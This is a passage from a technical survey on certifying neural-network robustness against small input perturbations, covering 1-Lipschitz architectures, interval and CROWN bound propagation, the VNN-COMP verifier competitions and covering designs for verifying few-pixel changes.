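Hein and Andriushchenko argued that global constants are a poor fit for robust classifiers. Ideally, the scores would be almost flat within each class and change steeply between classes, so a global constant would reflect only the steep parts, which may be far from the input in question. In their experiments with small networks and kernel methods (an older family of classifiers), the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, the computation needed for local bounds grows quickly with the number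 of layers. Luo and colleagues describe an integer programming method that finds the exact local constant of a ReLU network, but only for small networks. The CLEVER method estimates the local constant by sampling gradients. It scales better but gives no certificate, because the samples can miss the steepest point.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that global Lipschitz constants can, in principle, certify as well as local ones. If a local constant certifies a two-class classifier at radius ε on a finite set of points, then another classifier exists that assigns those points the same labels and whose global constant certifies all of them at the same radius.

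The proof uses the disjointness lemma, which implies that certified points with different answers are more than 2ε apart. If each input gets the answer of the nearest certified point, every certified point is therefore more than ε from the decision boundary. Let the score of an input be its distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input moves, so its global Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value is more than ε at every certified point.

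This is much the same nearest-neighbour construction that Yang and colleagues used, and it has the same weakness that training may not find a network like it. It still weakens the argument that global bounds must fail. They failed on ordinary networks because ordinary training does not keep the Lipschitz constant small.

### Building networks with constant 1

Most current designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases L2 distances, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz too. Such layers can still shrink the margins too much. For example, ten layers that each multiply their input by 0.1 shrink every margin by a factor of ten billion. The best layers preserve distances exactly, which for a square weight matrix W means that W is orthogonal (WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix).

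ReLU also discards information about negative numbers. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values without changing their size, so it doesn't weaken the signal. ReLU remains an option in networks with skip connections. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

Designers keep the weights orthogonal in three main ways.

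Training can push a layer's weight matrix W toward orthogonality by adding a penalty proportional to the squared norm of WᵀW − I. This method is simple, but it makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so a certifier still has to bound each layer's spectral norm. Power iteration, the usual tool, approaches that norm from below. It can therefore underestimate the norm and make the certified radius too large.

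**Parameterization.** Training can instead adjust an unrestricted matrix V, from which a formula produces an orthogonal W. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P. W = I − 2P is symmetric, so WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I, and W is a reflection. Some earlier formulas relied on infinite series or repeated approximation, and stopping early could leave a layer that slightly increased distances. The reflection formula doesn't need such approximation. For convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately to each spatial frequency in their network, BRONet.

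**Manifold optimization.** The third approach changes the training step, because an ordinary gradient step would not keep W orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies W by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training steps in large networks are small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually accurate enough. To remove the accumulated error, *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

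This method works for matrices but not directly for convolution filters. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a single channel with edges that wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore has no learned filters. It shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. These simpler operations let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

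### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network always gives valid certificates, but their radii can be close to zero unless training enlarges the margins. Certifying a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, requires a margin above √2 × 0.141 = 0.20. A hinge loss penalizes any shortfall, so a margin of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.05, and a margin of 0.20 or more gives a loss of zero.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, builds the certificate into the network as an extra class that means "cannot certify". Let Kⱼ be the Lipschitz constant of class j's score, and c the class with the highest score. The score of the extra class is the largest value, over all other classes j, of

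sⱼ(x) + (K_c + Kⱼ) · ε.

The extra class's score is the competitor's score plus the most that the competitor could gain on the winner within distance ε. If the winner has the highest score, no competitor can overtake it anywhere in the ball, and the network returns its answer with a certificate. Otherwise, the network abstains. For example, if the winner scores 2, the only competitor scores 1 and both Lipschitz constants are 1, the extra class scores 1 + 2ε. The network therefore answers at ε = 0.4 and abstains at ε = 0.6.

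The extra class can get the highest score during training but is never the correct label, so ordinary classification training pushes the network towards answers that are both correct and certified. Training also penalizes unnecessary steepness, because large Lipschitz constants raise the extra class's score. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues reported 63% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58. Researchers later found bugs in the published code that could produce false certificates, but the bugs don't affect the theorem.

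Abstention also allows a form of robustness that holds at every input, which the path lemma rules out for a useful classifier that never abstains. GloRo abstains in a band around the decision boundary. If it certifies its answers at radius ε/2, then by the disjointness lemma two inputs within ε of each other never get different answers, although it may abstain on one or both.

Because certified balls with different predicted classes cannot overlap, larger margins for some images can mean smaller ones for others. Lai and colleagues also showed that a small Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can achieve large margins on a whole training set. An earlier training loss rewarded larger margins on every image without limit. Lai and colleagues' loss, logit annealing, gives less weight to images that already have comfortable margins, so the others have more influence on training. On CIFAR-100,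 a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with a standard loss, 0.275 with the earlier margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing.

### Certified accuracy so far

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for L2 certificates. Lipschitz certificates take one run of the network, while smoothing needs many. The results below are for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, in percent. AOL is an earlier design by Prach and Lampert.

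| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
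| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Ranking networks by their certified accuracy at a single radius can therefore be misleading.

Extra training images helped more than the newer design. Adding four million images generated by a diffusion model raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. Without these images, enlarging LipNeXt further improved its clean accuracy but reduced its certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. After the images were added, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but raised certified accuracy at the two larger radii by less than one point.

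Generated data may not close the remaining gap. Brau and colleagues cite a study of adversarial training, which gives no certificates. The study used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Its fitted trend levels off at about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, BRONet reached 37.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 40.7% when trained with two million generated images. LipNeXt, which has two billion parameters, reached 41.2% without generated images, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. Its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's on equal data, but only half a point higher than that of the 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated images.

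The gain from size is clearer at a radius of 1. A LipNeXt model trained for that radius had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. In tests on 400 of the classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

Even a radius of 1 is too small to cover turning a single pixel from black to white.

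### Why standard attention has no constant

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many image models, but leaves out attention, their central component. Attention lets each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) collect information from the others. In the simplest form of attention, each token is a single number xᵢ, and its output is a weighted average of all the tokens, with the weight on xⱼ proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The input thus determines both the values in the average and their weights.

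Suppose three tokens have values 0, t and −t. The weights for the first token are all equal, so its output is 0. If that token increases slightly, weight moves from −t to t, and the output rises (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as the token. This slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases, so no finite K covers all inputs.

A finite constant does exist if the inputs are bounded. Luo and colleagues give several bounds on it, but these grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, and multiplying them over many layers can make a certificate useless. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar problem. It divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, so its slope grows without limit as those entries become nearly equal.

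L2 attention computes its weights from the squared distance between transformed tokens instead of their dot product. Its Lipschitz bound no longer depends on the magnitude of the inputs, but it still grows roughly as √n · log n for n tokens. LipsFormer scales vectors to length 1 before comparing them and replaces layer normalization with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its bound for attention grows as n². JaSMin keeps standard attention and adds a training penalty that reduces its local slope.

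Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they report that Lipschitz versions of transformers are more useful for stabilizing training.

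## Bounding a network's outputs over an Lp ball

A global Lipschitz constant summarizes a whole network in one number. Bound propagation keeps more detail by tracking the perturbation ball through the layers and computing a lower bound on each margin. The bounds only need to hold inside the ball, so they exist even for components without a global Lipschitz constant, such as attention.

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two ReLU neurons,

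h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

whose outputs are the scores of classes A and B. At the input (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 0, so the network answers A with a margin of 2. In L-infinity distance, the nearest tie is 1 away, at (1, 0), so the network is robust at every radius below 1. The margin theorem certifies only radii below 0.5, because a change of size ε can move each score by up to 2ε.

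### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, in the form of a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer, which computes Wx + b, turns this box into a new one with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Output i differs from its centre by Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ). This is at most Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and one corner of the box reaches that limit. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

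For the ball of L-infinity radius 0.6 around (1, 1), the steps are:

1. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 1.6.
2. x₁ + x₂ has centre 2 and radius 1.2, so it lies between 0.8 and 3.2. x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and the same radius, so it lies between −1.2 and 1.2.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and h₂ between 0 and 1.2.
4. The margin h₁ − h₂ is therefore at least 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

The true smallest margin in this ball is 0.8, so the network is robust, but intervals fail to prove it. Their bound combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at (0.4, 0.4), with the highest h₂, which occurs at (1.6, 0.4), and no input produces both. Intervals track the range of each value separately and ignore how the values depend on each other. For any radius ε up to 1, they bound the margin below by 2 − 4ε, so they certify only radii below 0.5, as the margin theorem does.

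Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the errors build up with depth. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its actual output range is −33 to 18.89, while the interval bounds are −56 and 32.

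### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), expresses the bounds as linear functions of the input, so that effects in opposite directions can cancel. The only obstacle is the ReLU, which CROWN encloses between two lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

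αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line holds because it joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the neuron's input range, and a convex function never rises above such a line between those ends. The lower line holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 otherwise. A neuron whose input cannot change sign in the ball needs no approximation, because its output is either always z or always 0. A neuron whose input can change sign is called unstable.

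CROWN works backwards from the margin. Wherever a neuron adds to the margin, CROWN replaces it with its lower line, and wherever a neuron subtracts from the margin, with its upper line. In the example, with radius 0.6:

1. The input of h₁ is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂.
2. h₂ subtracts from the margin. With l = −1.2 and u = 1.2, its upper line gives h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.6.
3. The margin is therefore at least (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.6 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6.
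4. At (1, 1) this linear function equals 1.4. Over the ball it can fall by at most 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.2.

The bound is positive, so CROWN proves the claim that intervals could not. Step 4 is Hölder's inequality again. For any linear function a · x + k and any Lp ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value is exactly

a · x₀ + k − ε · Lq(a), where Lq is the dual norm.

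The same rule gives the range of each neuron's input in the first layer, so both methods work for other Lp balls. (Hamming distance needs a different rule.) Here are the radii below which each method certifies the example:

| Ball | Intervals | Linear bounds | True distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any slope α between 0 and 1 for the lower line gives a valid bound, but the choice can affect how tight the bound is. In the network of Marzari and colleagues, the true lowest output is −33. Intervals give a lower bound of −56, and linear bounds with α = 0 raise this to −42. Changing α to 0.08 for one neuron raises it further, to about −40.7. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and a poor search only makes the bound looser.

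According to the *Examples* documentation for auto_LiRPA, a software library for these methods, interval bounds are usually very loose on its adversarially trained demonstration network. CROWN gives reasonably tight bounds almost instantly, and α-CROWN gives the tightest within a few seconds.

### Complete verification

At radius 0.8, linear bounds fail on the small network too, giving a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin when the true minimum is 0.4. A complete verifier can settle such cases by considering the two states of a ReLU separately. If z is at least 0, the neuron outputs z, and otherwise it outputs 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the smallest margin over an L1 or L-infinity ball. A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

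An early solution was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first lets them violate the ReLU rule. It then corrects the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two states only if repeated corrections fail, and many neurons never need this.

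Their test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs. Checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, three verifiers each solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

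Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They first compute a bound for the whole ball. If it is not positive, they split the problem in two, either by a neuron's state or by the range of an input, and compute a bound for each half. They keep splitting until every part has a positive bound or they find a counterexample. For the small network at radius 0.8, one split on the state of h₂ is enough:

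- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.4.

α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines this search with linear bounds. The β in its name refers to a way of using the condition that defines each half. Wherever z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on the margin minus βz over the whole ball is therefore also a valid lower bound on the margin in that half. As with α, gradient ascent looks for the best β, and any non-negative value is safe. This replaces most calls to a linear programming solver with matrix operations, which a graphics processor can run for many parts at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also hand the problem to an integer programming solver.

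### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it takes one run of the network. The hard part of the proof shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of three-term clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, which is the only case where max(0, c − a − b) equals 1. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes inputs that are neither true nor false. The sum of these penalties is a ReLU network that can reach zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

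Approximating the answer is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the L1 distance to the nearest adversarial example to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. If only 20 neurons are unstable in a given ball, there are at most about a million combinations, however large the network is. Smaller balls usually have fewer unstable neurons, and training can reduce the number further. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved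 all 100 of the competition's networks of this kind, which were built from formulas with up to 100 variables. Formulas of that size are also easy for dedicated 3-SAT solvers, so this result is not evidence against the theorems.

Exponential growth still occurs in practice. One of the competition's contributors ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% of those for one network.

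### Limits of relaxations

Branching takes a lot of computation, so tighter relaxations would help, but there is a limit to how tight they can get. In the small network at radius 0.8, the input of h₂ ranges from −1.6 to 1.6, and its output is 0 at the lower end and 1.6 at the upper end. Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, where the input is 0 and the output is 0.8, although a ReLU outputs 0 for that input. This false point produces the bound of −0.4. Even the tightest convex set around the ReLU, the triangle between 0, z and the upper line, contains it, so no choice of lines for this neuron can certify the network at radius 0.8.

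In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many verifiers, including CROWN, fit into one framework. For ReLU networks, the best bound this framework can give comes from a linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such programs for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the optimal bounds closed little of the gap between what earlier verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. They proved the framework's limit mathematically, but measured the remaining gap only on the networks they tested.

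Their framework assumes that the verifier relaxes each ReLU as a function of its single input z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* and related each neuron's output to all the values that feed into z. This removes the problem on the small network. Since x₂ is at least 0.2 in the ball, h₂ is at most x₁ − 0.2. The margin is therefore at least (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − 0.2) = x₂ + 0.2, which is at least 0.4, the exact answer. However, the number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier has to pick out the useful ones.

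In principle, a network can be designed so that interval bounds are nearly exact. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network closely approximates the function and has interval bounds that nearly match the function's range on every box. The classes in CIFAR-10's training set are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at an L∞ radius of 8/255, so there is also a network that intervals can certify on all those images. That network may be far too large to build, and training may never find it.

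Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved opposing results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that intervals cannot prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem because the requirement can depend on the network. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, spaced 2 apart and numbering on the order of 1/α, that no such network can classify while intervals prove it robust at radius α.

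Tighter relaxations help but have similar limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for some simple functions of several inputs, such as the larger of two numbers, no network computing the function can be bounded exactly on every box, even with the triangle relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that relaxations that treat several neurons jointly remain incomplete, even if they handle any fixed number of neurons and layers optimally. They also found that one can avoid this limit by adding a polynomial number of specially designed neurons to the network or by dividing the input region into parts, which is a form of branching.

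A certificate needs a positive bound only around the inputs in question, and that bound doesn't have to be exact. The theorems about exactness therefore don't directly limit certified accuracy, but they show that a verifier cannot rely on one convex relaxation for every network and every ball.

### Training networks for verification

Because loose bounds fail to certify ordinary networks, researchers train networks for which the bounds are tighter. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) popularized training with interval bounds in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For each training image, their method computes the worst scores that the intervals allow over the ball, then adjusts the weights to improve those scores.

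This training lowers accuracy because it penalizes useful weights as well as fragile ones. In the small network, when both neurons are active, the margin is 2x₂ because the effects of x₁ cancel. Interval bounds don't account for the cancellation and count the influence of x₁ twice. Training on them therefore discourages weights that cancel, although subtracting one signal from another is a natural way to ignore something irrelevant. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) derived the conditions under which interval bounds are exact for networks without activation functions. They found that these conditions severely restrict the weights, which they see as an explanation for the lost accuracy.

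Training with tighter relaxations often gives worse results than training with intervals. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) traced this to training losses that jump or change too sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes gradient descent unreliable. Interval bounds are loose but change smoothly enough to optimize.

Many recent methods compromise by using intervals for only part of the training loss. MTL-IBP, by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), adds a loss on adversarial examples to a loss on interval bounds, with a weight that sets the balance. A strong verifier then looks for the proofs after training. Ladner and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10 networks trained this way and verified with α,β-CROWN, in percent:

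| L-infinity radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. At 8/255, the verifier reaches a result for almost every image, so better results would have to come from different networks rather than faster verification.

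### The verification competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same problems and on rented hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track, which held those with fewer votes from the participants. The regular track had 2,699 problems. A verifier can be wrong either by giving a false proof or by failing to back up a claimed counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under two rules:

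| Verifier | Problems solved (strict rule) | Wrong answers (strict rule) | Wrong answers (with tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 90% | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 78% | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 69% | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 53% | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 41% | 0 | 19 |

Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when the organizers reran it. The other rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding can make the same network give slightly different outputs on different hardware. NNV had the highest strict score on the CIFAR-100 benchmark because it declared 190 of 200 images robust, partly with a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two verifiers must have disagreed on at least 19 images. With the tolerance, NNV received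 exactly 19 penalties and fell to last place on that benchmark. SobolBox has the most wrong answers because it infers robustness from samples, which is unsound.

The overall share of solved problems says little about large networks. Two-fifths of the regular problems came from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The networks in the whole competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of them:

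| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network here, but its benchmark has only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel. Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each were much harder. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 62.5% of their problems at a radius of only 1/255. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, the contributors had removed images that a basic form of CROWN could certify, so these percentages are lower than they would be on randomly chosen images. The problems also change from year to year, so the improvement on CIFAR-100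 is only a rough measure of progress.

The 2026 competition had thirteen verifiers and 3,373 regular problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 94% of the problems and giving one wrong answer, on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, came second with 92% and no wrong answers. Agate, a new verifier, gave the most wrong answers, 955. Its developer attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

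The entry SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It is a deliberately basic verifier that tries an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, so simple attacks find most of the counterexamples that any entry finds. But it produced only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982, because most of the proofs need more than one pass of linear bounds.

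### The gap on CIFAR-10

The 35.49% certified accuracy at 8/255 is a strong result for an ordinary convolutional network, but other designs have done better. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reached 40.39% with a network called SortNet. Each SortNet neuron sorts the absolute values of its shifted inputs and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A neuron's output therefore cannot change by more than the largest change among its inputs, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in L-infinity distance and needs no relaxation. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) improved the best result by 1.39 points, to about 42%, using generated training images.

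The best accuracy under attack at the same radius is about 74%, from the adversarial training study that Brau and colleagues cite. The two figures come from different networks, and nobody knows how much of the 32-point gap is due to adversarial examples that the attacks missed and how much to robustness that no verifier can prove in a reasonable time. Certifiable networks are also much less accurate on unaltered images. SortNet classifies only 55% of them correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%.

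## Proving robustness when any few pixels may change

Hölder's inequality gives the smallest value of a linear function over an Lp ball, but not over a Hamming ball of radius t, where any t pixels can take any allowed values. The work described here counts a change to a colour pixel as one change, not one per colour channel.

If the attacker had to name the pixels in advance, the problem would be an ordinary one. The images that differ from x only in five named pixels form a box, in which those five pixels vary freely and the others stay fixed. Interval and linear bounds can handle a box, but there are far too many boxes:

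| Pixels changed | Sets of pixels in a 28 × 28 image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80 million |
| 4 | 15.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | 316 trillion |

At a thousand proofs per second, checking every set of five pixels would take 77 years.

Enclosing the whole ball in one box can't prove robustness, even if only one pixel may change. Any pixel might change, so the smallest box around the ball lets every pixel take every value at once. This box contains all possible images, and no useful classifier gives them all the same answer.

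### The covering lemma

We can check far fewer boxes by letting more than t pixels change in each. We choose sets of pixels, called blocks, so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. If, for every block, the network gives the answer f(x) to all images that differ from x only inside that block, then the network is robust at x with Hamming radius t.

To prove this, take any image x′ that differs from x in at most t pixels. List those pixels, adding others if needed to reach t. Some block contains every pixel on the list, and x′ is the same as x outside that block, so the proof for the block covers x′.

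For example, take a classifier with seven pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). All seven are black in the input, and the margin is

10 − 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄ − x₅ − x₆ − x₇.

If an attacker can change any two pixels, there are 21 pairs to consider. Seven blocks of three pixels cover them all:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Each block contains three pairs, and no pair appears in two blocks. Mathematicians call this arrangement the Fano plane and its blocks "lines". Any two points lie on exactly one line.

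The margin is lowest when all three pixels in a block turn white. For {1, 4, 5}, it falls to 10 − 6 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer doesn't change. The margin also stays positive for five other blocks, but it falls to −1 for {1, 2, 3}. This doesn't show that the classifier is fragile, because the attacker would need to change all three pixels. We can split the failed block into {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, whose lowest margins are 1, 2 and 5. These are all positive, which completes the proof in 10 checks instead of 21.

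### Calzone and CoVerD

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen used this lemma in 2023 to build Calzone, a complete verifier for Hamming balls. Calzone covers the image with blocks of equal size and passes each one to a fast verifier for boxes. If a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks, as in the example. It can't split a failed block of exactly t pixels further, so it passes it to an integer programming solver.

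Larger blocks reduce the number needed to cover every set of pixels, but they let more pixels change at once, so more of the proofs fail. Covering every set of five pixels in a 28 × 28 image takes at least 17 million blocks of 30 pixels, compared with at least 446,000 blocks of 60 pixels. To choose block sizes, Calzone samples random blocks of up to 99 pixels and measures how often the proofs succeed and how long they take. It then minimizes the expected total time with dynamic programming, which builds the best plan for large blocks from the best plans for smaller ones. It takes the coverings from a database.

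Calzone's tests covered networks for several image datasets, with up to five pixels changed. Most proofs took a few minutes, and the hardest took a few hours.

Its successor, CoVerD, uses more efficient coverings. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues introduced it in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). The coverings come from higher-dimensional relatives of the Fano plane, in which any t points lie on a common hyperplane. These geometries exist only for certain numbers of points, which rarely match the number of pixels in an image. CoVerD therefore starts with a geometry that has too many points, assigns the pixels to some of them at random, and deletes the rest from every block. Deleting point 7 from the Fano plane, for instance, leaves

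{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {3, 5, 6},

which still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels.

For four changed pixels, one suitable geometry has 292,561 points and the same number of hyperplanes, with 12,720 points on each. After CoVerD deletes all but 784 points, the blocks contain 784 × 12,720 / 292,561 = 34 pixels on average. The paper's running example uses a covering with 292,561 blocks, and the verification took 23.5 minutes. If every block had exactly 34 pixels, at least 336,000 blocks would be necessary. Coverings with blocks of unequal size can use fewer because a block twice as large covers about 16 times as many sets of four.

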